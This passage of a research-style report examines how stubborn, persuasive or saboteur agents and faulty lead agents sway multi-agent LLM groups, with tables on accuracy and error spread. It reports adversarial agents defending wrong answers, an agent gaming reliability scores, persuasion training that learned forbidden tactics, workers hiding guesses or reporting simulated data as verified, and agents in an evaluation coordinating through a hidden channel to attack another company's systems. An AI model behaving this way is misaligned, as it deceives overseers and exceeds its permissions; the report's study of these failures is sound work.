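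4. Mark the questions on which the best member and the majority disagreed, and score the group on those separately.

Splitting the questions matters because the best score in a group is partly luck. If four agents are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their highest score on 100 questions will average about 75 percent. A group exactly as good as its members would then seem to score about five points below its best member.

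| Group's score | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Below the average and the vote | It follows agents that are confident and wrong | Whether the most influential agent is often wrong when it disagrees with the rest |
| Above the average, below the best member | It compromises, or follows the best member only sometimes | Whether final answers lie between the members' answers |
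| About equal to the best member | It follows that member, or its errors and gains cancel out | The questions on which the best member and the majority disagreed |
| Above the best member | It follows different agents on different questions, or finds new answers | How often the group is right when no member was |

The questions from step 4 are needed because overall accuracy can hide both errors. Suppose the second half has 200 questions. On 20 of them the best member is right and the majority wrong, and the group gets eight right. On another 15 the majority is right and the best member wrong, and the group gets 12 right. If the group matches both on all the other questions, it loses 12 answers and gains 12 compared with its best member, so their scores are equal. It also beats the majority vote by five questions. These scores suggest that the group follows its best member, but it failed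 to do so on 12 of the 20 questions where that member was right and the majority wrong.

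## What an insistent agent can do when it is wrong

A team that compromises with its expert will also compromise with an agent that is wrong. If that agent never changes its answer, each compromise brings the others closer to it, and the group can end up adopting that answer even if no other agent held it at first.

### Why yielding agents drift to the stubborn agent's answer

In the three-agent example of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a very stubborn agent held 84 percent of the influence. An agent that never changes its belief can gain all of it. Suppose five agents start with no belief in a wrong answer, and a sixth is always certain of it. In each round, each of the five gives 10 percent of its weight to the sixth agent and 90 percent to the belief the five currently share, *x*. That belief becomes 0.1 + 0.9*x*, so it moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward certainty each round and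 approaches 1. The last two columns show what happens if the five also keep giving some weight to their starting belief.

| Round | No weight on starting belief | 10 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

If the five agents put no weight on their starting beliefs, they favour the wrong answer from the seventh round on. Trusting the stubborn sixth agent less would only delay this, so, as *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* points out, a stubborn agent needs neither competence nor a good reputation to sway the others. Keeping 10 percent of the weight on their starting beliefs is just enough to hold the five agents' belief in the wrong answer below one half. A second stubborn agent with the right answer and the same weight as the first would hold that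 belief at exactly one half.

The attachment that protects the five from a wrong agent would protect them equally well from a correction.

### One wrong agent among six

Abedini and colleagues, who wrote that paper, tested the prediction on groups of six agents over ten rounds. They used 100 common-sense questions, 100 questions about choosing a software tool, and six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. They gave one agent in each group a random wrong answer as its own belief and told it to keep defending that answer and rebutting the others.

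The researchers kept only the questions that all the other agents got right without the insistent agent, and counted how often an agent started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. This happened in 33 percent of cases when everyone could read everyone else. When all messages passed through one central agent, it happened in 65 percent of cases if the insistent agent was in the centre and 24 percent if it was at the edge. The other agents' accuracy on these questions therefore fell from 100 percent to at most 67, 35 and 76 percent, respectively. A few of these agents might have gone wrong in a second run even without the insistent agent, because the researchers selected the questions after everyone had finished right only once.

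The equation predicts the same order. The table gives the insistent agent's share of the group's final average belief, assuming that each of the other agents takes 80 percent of its final belief from the agents it hears, weighted equally.

| Group size | In the centre | Everyone connected | At the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 54% | 40% |
| 12 | 82% | 33% | 21% |
| 24 | 81% | 18% | 11% |

Adding agents dilutes the influence of a wrong one unless every agent has to listen to it. In tests with four to eight agents, larger groups generally lost fewer right answers, but this gain could not make up for a wrong agent in the centre. The equation, fitted to the earlier rounds, explained 77 to 97 percent of the variation in beliefs in rounds 8 to 10. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the groups usually settled within ten rounds and beliefs that have stopped changing are easy to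 predict.

Prompting the other agents to be more persuasive also reduced the damage, and did so more consistently than any other change to their character. The best results came from prompting them to be both persuasive and stubborn. These prompts had little effect on Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, which did not reliably keep to the assigned character.

### A good record in the wrong hands

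Abedini and colleagues also gave the agents evidence of who was reliable. A program scored each agent on ten questions with known answers and printed the score beside its later messages. An agent that got eight right scored 0.8², or 0.64. The researchers prompted the other agents to follow high scorers rather than the majority. In one version, the insistent agent answered the ten scored questions correctly before it began to defend wrong answers. The table shows how often the others abandoned right answers, averaged over the three positions.

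| Model | No scores | Scores | Scores, insistent agent right at first | The same, with later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Outdated scores did far more harm than no scores. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead without scores but the easiest to mislead with a false one, probably because it followed the instruction about scores most faithfully. In the last column, the program kept checking a random fifth of the questions and updating the scores. This removed most of the extra harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no scores.

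### When the wrong agent argues well

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which one agent argued coherently and confidently for wrong answers. This agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 percent. Simple protective instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Supporting documents could make the agent more credible even when they matched the question poorly.

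Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help either, which seems to conflict with Abedini and colleagues' experiment, where larger groups did help. The kind of influence may explain the difference. In the equation, each opinion has less weight as the number of opinions grows. But however many agents read an argument, each can find it convincing and may then repeat it, so extra agents give little protection unless some of them can see what is wrong with it.

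Repeated appeals can make a model change many of its answers. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 56 percent of a set of hard exam questions correctly. After three misleading appeals, its accuracy fell to 27 percent because it abandoned 51 percent of its right answers. Three appeals for the right answer corrected 85 percent of its wrong ones. Persistence was therefore at least as effective in promoting right answers as wrong ones, but a group benefits only if the persistent agent is right. GPT-4o also faced the persuader without any peers who could object.

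Training a model to persuade can unintentionally create this problem. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models rewarded only for success drifted toward effective but improper strategies. Starting them on examples of proper persuasion helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. Some models correctly listed the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them. Training could also make a persuader worse at detecting fabricated claims, so it may become harder to argue with and less able to notice that it is wrong.

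Some models are stubborn without any such training or instruction. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20 discuss photographs of plants. Grok changed its diagnosis in only 1.3 percent of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 of its changes. The study concludes that a persuasive agent is not necessarily correct. But much of Grok's influence was due to Qwen-VL's readiness to change its diagnosis, since Qwen-VL made 1,206 of the 1,500 changes that the agents attributed to a peer. GPT-4.1 cited Grok 122 times and the much more flexible Qwen-VL 145 times, so stubbornness gave Grok no advantage with GPT-4.1.

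### Blocking a group and being diluted by it

A disruptive agent can stop a group from agreeing without persuading anyone. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B had to settle on a number and had no reason to prefer one over another. A single agent that tried to prevent agreement made the success rate collapse. When every agent was cooperating, larger groups still agreed less often, and so did groups whose prompts mentioned that a disruptive agent might be present.

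In the classical theory of computer networks, agreement is possible as long as fewer than a third of the members are faulty. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups of language models can fail to agree even when the faulty share is well within that limit. The groups reached agreement again when a program filtered their proposals with a classical rule that discards the most extreme values before they can affect the others. The rule suits numbers because a wrong number often stands out, but a plausible wrong answer to an exam question may not.

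Compromise may have diluted a saboteur's terrible survival ranking in the teams of Pappu and colleagues, but repeated compromise with an agent that never moves should pull the team toward that agent's ranking. If three teammates had given the saboteur a quarter of their weight in each of four rounds, they would have moved 68 percent of the way to its ranking. They must have given it much less weight or kept returning to their own views. The worst possible ranking is also easy to reject, because it puts oxygen near the bottom of a list of supplies for the Moon. A saboteur that misplaced only two or three items by a few places would be a harder test, though it could also do less damage.

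### Committed minorities

An agent may also prevail if it has allies that never give way. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with populations that had already agreed on a name. At each step, two random agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last few games, usually five, and the prompt did not mention a wider population. The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter.

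Populations of most models nearly always settled on M when there were no committed agents, although individual agents had shown no clear preference at the start. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
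| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In similar experiments with people, the rest of a group switched once about 25 percent of its members insisted on an alternative. No single threshold fits the models, and for some of them the choice of letter mattered as much as the number of agents insisting on it. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q even when no agent insisted on another letter, while two-thirds of a Llama 2 population had to insist on Q before the rest gave up M.

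Short memories help explain how a minority can tip a population. With five committed agents among 24, there is about a 7 percent chance that most of an ordinary agent's last five partners were committed. If that agent switches, its next partners meet one more agent using the new letter, so they become more likely to switch too. With one committed agent, the 7 percent chance falls below 0.1 percent, and the old convention usually survives.

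Neither letter was right, and the agents earned points for matching their partners, so switching was sensible once enough others had done it. The experiment suggests how a few agents could change a team's file format or naming scheme, but it provides little evidence about whether they could make the team accept a false claim.

### Conduct that peers take as permission

Agents can influence each other through their actions as well as their arguments. Anderson's 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a group of OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had found an unintended way to leave each other messages. In its recorded reasoning, one agent gave its peers' involvement as a reason to continue.

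That reasoning treats other agents' conduct as evidence that an action is allowed, although none of them had the authority to allow it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to each other. Anderson cautions that the strength of the influence is unclear. Agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have served more as an excuse than a motive. There is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack, but that may be because agents that would have objected never saw the messages.

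### Allies, repetition and a way to check

In the study by Ko and colleagues, one or two wrong peers out of five did little harm, while in Abedini and colleagues' study, a single wrong agent turned a third of right answers wrong in fully connected groups. The number of rounds probably explains much of the difference. Ko's deciding agent read one set of messages and answered. Over ten rounds, an insistent agent can win over one peer, which then argues for the same answer, so a lone opponent may end up with a majority. A developer can check the log to see whether agents that changed sides early went on to argue for the new answer.

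Repetition and argument are harder to separate, because an agent that insists for ten rounds usually gives new reasons as it goes. Replaying the debate with the agent's first message repeated in place of its later ones would show how much the new reasons add. The set-up can matter too. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, in which an advisor misled a team leader, found that the outcome depended on the leader's prompt, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names. The leader's standard prompt already warned it about the advisor.

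Giving agents a way to check answers is the most promising protection, because it doesn't require them to become stubborn toward everyone. The evidence is indirect. A lone strong model helped weaker partners more in mathematics, where they could follow its steps, than on general exam questions. Scores based on ten checked answers also reduced the harm in all five models, except when the insistent agent had deliberately answered those ten correctly. A direct test would give the same group the same insistent agent and the same questions, once with a calculator or test program and once without. The tool should reduce harmful revisions without reducing beneficial ones. If both fall, the agents have probably just become harder to persuade.

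## Tracing the errors of a lead agent

Unlike an insistent agent, which has to persuade its peers, a lead agent can pass on a mistake in its plan or instructions without persuading anyone. The designer has told the workers to carry out the lead's assignments, and they often see no other version of the task, so the mistake can become the group's answer.

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) recorded many such mistakes. They asked a lead agent without web access simple questions, such as the release years of five books. The lead wrote a brief for each item, and a worker running on the same model searched the web and sent back only its answer. One of the books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. The lead, GPT-5, asked its worker when Lord Huron's song of the same name came out. The worker correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, but the user had asked about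 the novel.

### From a wrong plan to a confident summary

A lead can make a mistake when it divides up the work, before it writes any brief. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a lead that split a Minecraft crafting job among three workers: one looked up the recipe, one checked the inventory and one crafted the item. An agent working alone did the same kind of job in three turns. With a lead and the same computing budget, average success on these tasks fell from 57 to 28 percent.

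Briefs go wrong when the lead adds details the user never gave. When GPT-5 told a worker what kind of work a title was, it was right for 93 percent of older books but only 6 percent of books published after its training data ended. It probably matched unfamiliar titles to older works it knew. Such errors seem to have lowered accuracy on recent questions. Averaged over GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, agents that searched the web themselves answered 77 percent of older questions and 75 percent of recent ones correctly, while leads that had to delegate scored 77 and 66 percent. GPT-5 lost the most on recent economic growth rates, where it scored 89 percent alone and 35 percent as a lead.

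A worker may follow a wrong brief even after finding evidence against it. For *The Calamity Club*, another novel from 2026, GPT-5, as lead, told a worker to find the release year of the most notable film with that title. The worker's search results mentioned the novel three times, but the worker guessed 1913, and the lead gave that as its final answer.

The lead may also never learn of a worker's doubts. In one run, the lead told a worker to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visits. The worker didn't report this, so the lead kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that systems become overconfident when they ignore how uncertainty passes from one component to the next. It proposes attaching a signal of uncertainty, taken from the agent's internal state, to each handover. A written note would be simpler,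 but Stojanovska and colleagues saw only limited gains when they told workers to report failed searches.

### Obedience and missing information

The workers that looked up the song and the film had different information, although their failures look the same in the final answers. The song worker had no way of knowing that the user meant a novel. The film worker saw the novel but not the user's question, so it couldn't tell that the user wanted the novel. It could still have reported that it had found no such film. "Obedience" is too simple a description of what it did, since it lacked some information and also hid a guess.

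A developer can separate the causes by giving a worker the same wrong brief in four versions:

1. The brief alone.
2. The brief and the user's original question.
3. The brief, the question and a document that shows the brief is wrong.
4. The same three texts, with the brief presented as a peer's suggestion.

If adding the user's question is enough to correct the answer, the worker lacked information. If the worker still follows the lead after reading the document, but corrects a peer who makes the same mistake, it is obeying the lead. If it repeats the mistake whether it comes from the lead or a peer, it probably overlooked the evidence or couldn't use it. Experiments with titles that carry no power can't distinguish these causes, because a lead assigns the work.

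Agents may receive evidence but fail to use it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes this failure from information lost in communication, and reports that even complete messages can be hard for models to use. Sending every worker the full record may therefore not be enough.

Missing information still seems to matter. When a website refused access to a page, agents working alone got about 73 percent of the affected items right, compared with 54 percent for leads that had to delegate. An agent working alone sees the refusal and can try another source, whereas a lead sees only what its worker reports. Some of the gap may reflect differences in the questions, because the two set-ups may not have encountered blocked pages on the same items.

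### Following an error back to its origin

The agent that writes the wrong answer is often not the one that made the original mistake. The following procedure helps find the origin:

1. Check that an agent wrote the final answer at all.
2. Identify the false belief or wrong goal behind the answer, and search backwards for the earliest plan, brief or note that contains it.
3. Follow every handover from there. Record what the sender wrote, what the receiver could see, and which doubts dropped out.
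4. List the contrary evidence that each agent had at the time. Record whether the agent used it, mentioned it and carried on, ignored it, or never received it.
5. Restore the run to the moment before the first wrong state, correct only that state, and run the group several times from there.

In the *Calamity Club* case, the first error is the word "film" in the brief. The error then passes to the worker's search, its guess and the lead's final answer. Only the worker had evidence against it. A developer could test this account by replacing "film" with the user's own wording and running the search again. If the answer is still wrong, the brief wasn't the only problem.

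*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs in a similar way, but without rerunning them. Of these, 29 came from Magentic-One, in which a lead directs agents that browse, read files and write code, and 59 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of named experts. In these two systems, the error typically entered 18 percent of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, a median of five recorded steps, each a point where an agent reused the wrong belief, linked the error's origin to the visible failure. The number of messages between origin and failure could be much higher, with a median of 18 in Magentic-One.

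In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the experts never saw the real question. The corpus of runs from these two systems came with human labels for the decisive mistake. In 37 of 88 runs, the new tracing found that the error began before the labeled mistake, usually in a plan or fact sheet containing a wrong assumption that an agent later acted on.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those 68 runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Contrary evidence was present in 90 percent of the Magentic-One failures. The study calls this evidence unused, but the 90 percent includes any runs in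 which an agent did act on it.

These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. The sample contains only failures, and a group that noticed and corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded and been excluded. A fairer estimate would also include successful runs and the errors that agents caught.

Lead agents rarely solved the problems they noticed. Magentic-One's lead keeps a progress record, which often showed that the group was stuck in a loop. The lead then changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop. No response fully removed the original error in any of the 95 runs. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in an estimated 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it after being restored.

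Claude did the tracing by reading each run in full, and people have not yet checked a sample of its records. In 59 percent of the runs with human labels, Claude placed the origin of the error within one message of where the labelers did. The procedure starts with the final answer because sometimes no agent wrote it. A text search of all 58 Magentic-One runs in the corpus, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, found that a content filter had blocked the lead's progress check and crashed 26 of them. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed an answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of the 25.

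Asking a model to predict the result of a rerun is a poor substitute for actually doing the rerun. Lu and colleagues got no consistent improvement from using a more capable model or better prompting.

### Why a vote can't correct a shared brief

Suppose three workers each give a wrong answer 10 percent of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the group is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, with probability

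3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

So the vote reduces the error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent. Now suppose that a lead writes one brief for all three, that the brief is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that every worker obeys it. A wrong brief then always produces a wrong answer, and the group's error rate is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.125,

or 12.5 percent. Finally, suppose that each worker rejects a bad brief half the time and then works as usual. After a bad brief, a worker is wrong with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the majority is wrong with probability

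3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.55³ = 0.575.

The overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.575 + 0.9 × 0.028, or 8.3 percent. The table extends the example to other rejection rates and to five workers.

| Bad briefs that each worker rejects | Group wrong, three workers | Group wrong, five workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| All | 2.8% | 0.9% |

With obedient workers, adding more votes cannot bring the error rate below 10 percent, because every bad brief still leads to a wrong answer. Even when each worker rejects half of the bad briefs, adding workers helps only when the brief is good. After a bad brief, each worker is more likely to be wrong than right, so a majority of five is wrong slightly more often than a majority of three (59 percent compared with 57). Adding workers helps after a bad brief only if each worker has more than about a 56 percent chance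 of rejecting it.

The example assumes that workers notice bad briefs independently, but copies of one model may all miss the same bad brief. If five workers each reject 80 percent of bad briefs and always reject the same ones, the group's error rate is 2.8 percent instead of 2.1 percent. The example also assumes that rejecting a brief has no downside, but a real worker may reject a good brief and waste its time on the wrong task.

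### Predicting how far an error will spread

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between shared and separate errors in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, which tested three Qwen models in six kinds of group, including debates, voting groups and hierarchies. When every agent that received the shared task was given a false statement, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent saw the statement. A lead that repeats a false claim in every brief exposes its workers in much the same way, although in this experiment the error came with the task, not from a lead.

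The study also includes a method for predicting how much an error will affect the final answer. The researchers ran each question with and without an error and had another model rate how much the content of each agent's input and output changed. From these ratings they estimated what share of the error in earlier messages reaches each agent, and what share of that the agent passes on. To make the prediction, they multiplied these shares along each path through the group and added the products.

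Suppose a lead's plan contains an error of size 0.4. Three workers each receive all of it and pass on half, so each report contains an error of 0.2. If the agent that writes the final answer takes in 30 percent of the error in each report and passes on all that it takes in, the answer has an error of 3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. If only one worker had received the error, the answer's error would have been 0.06.

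The model was good at predicting which combinations of group and error would be worst affected. Its predicted ranking correlated at 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that related the initial error directly to the final one. It was less good at predicting the size of the effect. Its predictions were typically off by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26.

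A related calculation, run in reverse, can help trace errors to their source. Yu and colleagues disabled the first agent in a group and tried to identify it from the changes further along. Choosing the agent whose work had worsened most identified the right one 43 percent of the time. Subtracting the decline each agent had inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77 percent. Real errors would probably be harder to trace, because a plausible but mistaken plan is harder to spot than the placeholder a disabled agent returns.

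Errors don't always grow as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), three agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3 70B answered in turn. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77. Each agent saw the original prompt as well as the earlier answers, so it could go back to the question itself, which the worker that looked up a song could not do.

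### When a lead contains errors

A lead can also catch its workers' mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared five ways of organising agents on six kinds of task, using models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their best-known figures are amplification factors, which they estimated from the text that agents produced while working. The table lists these factors alongside the share of tasks that failed.

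| Structure | Amplification factor | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Separate workers | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Workers that debate | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Workers with a lead | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Workers with a lead and messages between peers | 5.1 | 54.8% |

The factor of 17.2 estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often separate workers failed. Their failure rate rose by only about a fifth. Once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency, the factor didn't significantly predict success (p = 0.66).

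A lead brought the failure rate back to about that of a single agent. The comparison with separate workers favors the lead, because a program joined their answers without a vote or any check. The lead compared the workers' reasoning before combining it, but debating workers, who could challenge each other, did about as well. So the benefit seems to come from checking, which doesn't require a lead. This result doesn't conflict with the voting example, where the lead itself is the source of the error, because comparing three reports won't reveal a mistake that all three took from the brief.

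It is less clear whether a group can do better than its lead. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a central agent read six other agents' verdicts on whether a news claim was true and then decided for the group. The group was right 82 percent of the time with GPT-4o in the centre, but 77 percent with GPT-3.5 there, even though three of the outer agents ran on GPT-4o. The study concludes that the central agent's competence limits the group and that stronger agents around it can't reliably compensate.

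The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because three of the outer agents always used the same model as the central agent. The swap therefore also changed the group from four copies of GPT-4o and three of GPT-3.5 to three of GPT-4o and four of GPT-3.5. A five-point difference could also be due to chance, since the standard errors are reported only as below 9 points.

The central agent's influence was also partly built in, because the formula that combined the verdicts weighted them by confidence and gave the central agent extra weight. If all seven agents were equally confident, the central agent had a third of the total weight, and it took at least five of the other six to overrule it. The central agent also agreed more often with agents running on its own model, by 8 to 13 points in the four groups that combined a stronger and a weaker model. Han and colleagues call this a bias,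 but copies of one model would agree more often even without a bias, because they make similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a web-research task. In all three model families, groups with a weak lead and strong workers did better than groups with a strong lead and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, a weaker lead directing strong workers also beat an all-strong group, by 42 to 32 percent, but the same mix hurt the OpenAI and Google groups.

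The difference may lie in what the central agent had to do. In the news task, it had to judge each claim itself, so its own knowledge affected every answer. In web research, the workers found the evidence, so a lead agent of modest ability could do well enough if it divided the question sensibly and passed on their findings.

A developer can test a particular lead by changing its model while keeping its role and permissions the same. Removing the lead would exaggerate its importance, since the group may not run without it. Lu and colleagues scored how evenly importance was spread across the agents in a group with a lead on Minecraft planning, with 1 meaning equally. The score was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the agents' models. Much of the importance that a few agents seemed to have therefore came from their place in the group's structure.

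## Deciding who should lead and how others should disagree

Much of a lead agent's importance comes from its position, so a designer should first ask whether the group needs that position. Researchers on human teams have long argued that a leader helps only by supplying something the team lacks, and that capable people with a clear task may lack nothing. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested this idea on teams of three agents.

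### Whether to have a lead

The three agents ran on the same open model and first answered each question separately. Rules modelled on one of three human leadership styles then chose the next step:

- A *transactional* leader checks each answer against a standard and either accepts it or sends it back.
- A *transformational* leader sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line to explore.
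- A *situational* leader reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and closes it when they agree.

Every style started from the same saved answers, so Kwak could compare it with a majority vote on those answers and with a leaderless discussion. The main experiment tested three styles on three models and four sets of questions, and only two of the 36 combinations clearly beat the vote. Both came from Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, where the situational style gained 8.7 points and the transformational style 5.7. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in that case and four others, including a separate test on hard mathematics.

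| Model and questions | Vote on first answers | Discussion without a leader | Situational leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, social norms | 42.7 | 43.3 | 51.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, social norms | 38.7 | 38.3 | 38.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, likeliest explanation | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, hard mathematics | 60.4 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, hard mathematics | 78.4 | 94.4 | 85.6 |

A leader's gain over the vote is

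*w* × *r* − (1 − *w*) × *d*,

where *w* is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong, *r* is the share of wrong votes that the leader repairs, and *d* is the share of right votes that it spoils. Across the main experiment, the situational leader repaired 14.0 percent of wrong votes and spoiled 4.1 percent of right ones. At those rates it helps only if the vote is wrong on more than 4.1/(14.0 + 4.1), or about 23 percent, of questions. If the vote is wrong on 10 percent, the leader costs the team 2.3 points.

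A leader also has to correct mistakes that the agents wouldn't correct by themselves. In mathematics, checking a wrong answer tends to expose the error, so agents without a leader did better than agents with one. On moral dilemmas that had divided human judges, discussion corrected no more than a few percent of the wrong votes, with or without a leader, probably because agents can't work out what a crowd happened to prefer by reasoning carefully.

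Kwak also let a language model coordinate the team in its own words, without any of these rules. This lowered Gemma's accuracy by 5.7 to 8.3 points on all four sets of questions, so just telling an agent to lead a discussion may do harm. The evidence that a leader can help is limited. It comes from one model on one kind of question, where the team got only about half of the answers right. The agents also had the same information and no work to divide, so the experiment can't show whether a large project needs someone to plan it.

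### How to choose the lead

A designer who wants a lead agent can pick the one with the best record, let the agents elect one, or train an agent to lead. The record has to come from the same kind of task, because the best agent at one task may be the worst at another. Gemini, for example, was the best at counting disks but the worst at spotting sabotage.

Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train a Leader*, compared training a leader with several ways of choosing among agents. Their leader, Qwen2.5 7B, worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and another copy of Qwen. The three agents each wrote a solution, the leader read all three and wrote its own, and the agents then revised theirs. This continued for five rounds. The researchers trained only the leader, first on examples of solutions in which a mistake is corrected halfway through, and then by rewarding it for right answers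 on questions that the team didn't find easy. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Method | Broad exam | Reasoning puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone, untrained | 73.4 | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Mixed team debates without a leader | 77.1 | 78.5 | 65.3 |
| Untrained Qwen leads | 73.1 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| A trained selector picks agents from the question alone | 77.0 | 76.8 | 65.1 |
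| A trained leader picks one agent's answer | 75.0 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| A trained leader writes its own answer | 78.2 | 88.2 | 76.2 |
| The same trained leader, without a team | 75.7 | 85.5 | 72.9 |

Putting the untrained model in charge was worse than leaderless debate on two of the three tests, which agrees with Kwak's result. Training the leader made a large difference, but much of the gain came from making it better at answering questions. Between half and four-fifths of its gain over untrained Qwen remained when it worked alone. Working with the team added another 2.5 to 3.3 points. The method also kept its advantage when the researchers limited every method to 40 generated answers per question.

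Training a leader this way requires many tasks whose answers a program can check. The AI Village's method of training on examples of the desired behaviour rewards how a leader behaves rather than the results. Its election had no comparison group, so it can't show whether voting picks better leaders. For most teams, a record on past tasks is the easiest sound basis for choosing a leader.

### What authority to give

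When a team of agents divides its work, each agent may do its own part properly while nobody checks the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them would cost $108,000, which is more than the $100,000 allowed for all 100. The program could not meet both goals, so whoever built it had to decide which one to give up.

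In some runs, a single agent built the program. In others, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each part to a coder, and the coders could not write to each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team scored about 59 points lower than the single agent, so its program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

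Results from a second task are evidence against the idea that stronger models make worse teams. In this task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model behaves alone or in one team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

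Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various changes to the team. In the most successful version, the manager named one coder as *safety lead*, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any file. The manager also wrote a document stating what the whole program had to achieve, and every coder received it. The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, with a single agent for comparison.

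| Change | Sepsis, all five models | Sepsis, Mythos Preview | News, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 54.2 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 78.9 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 53.5 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 84.2 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 59.5 | 12.4 |

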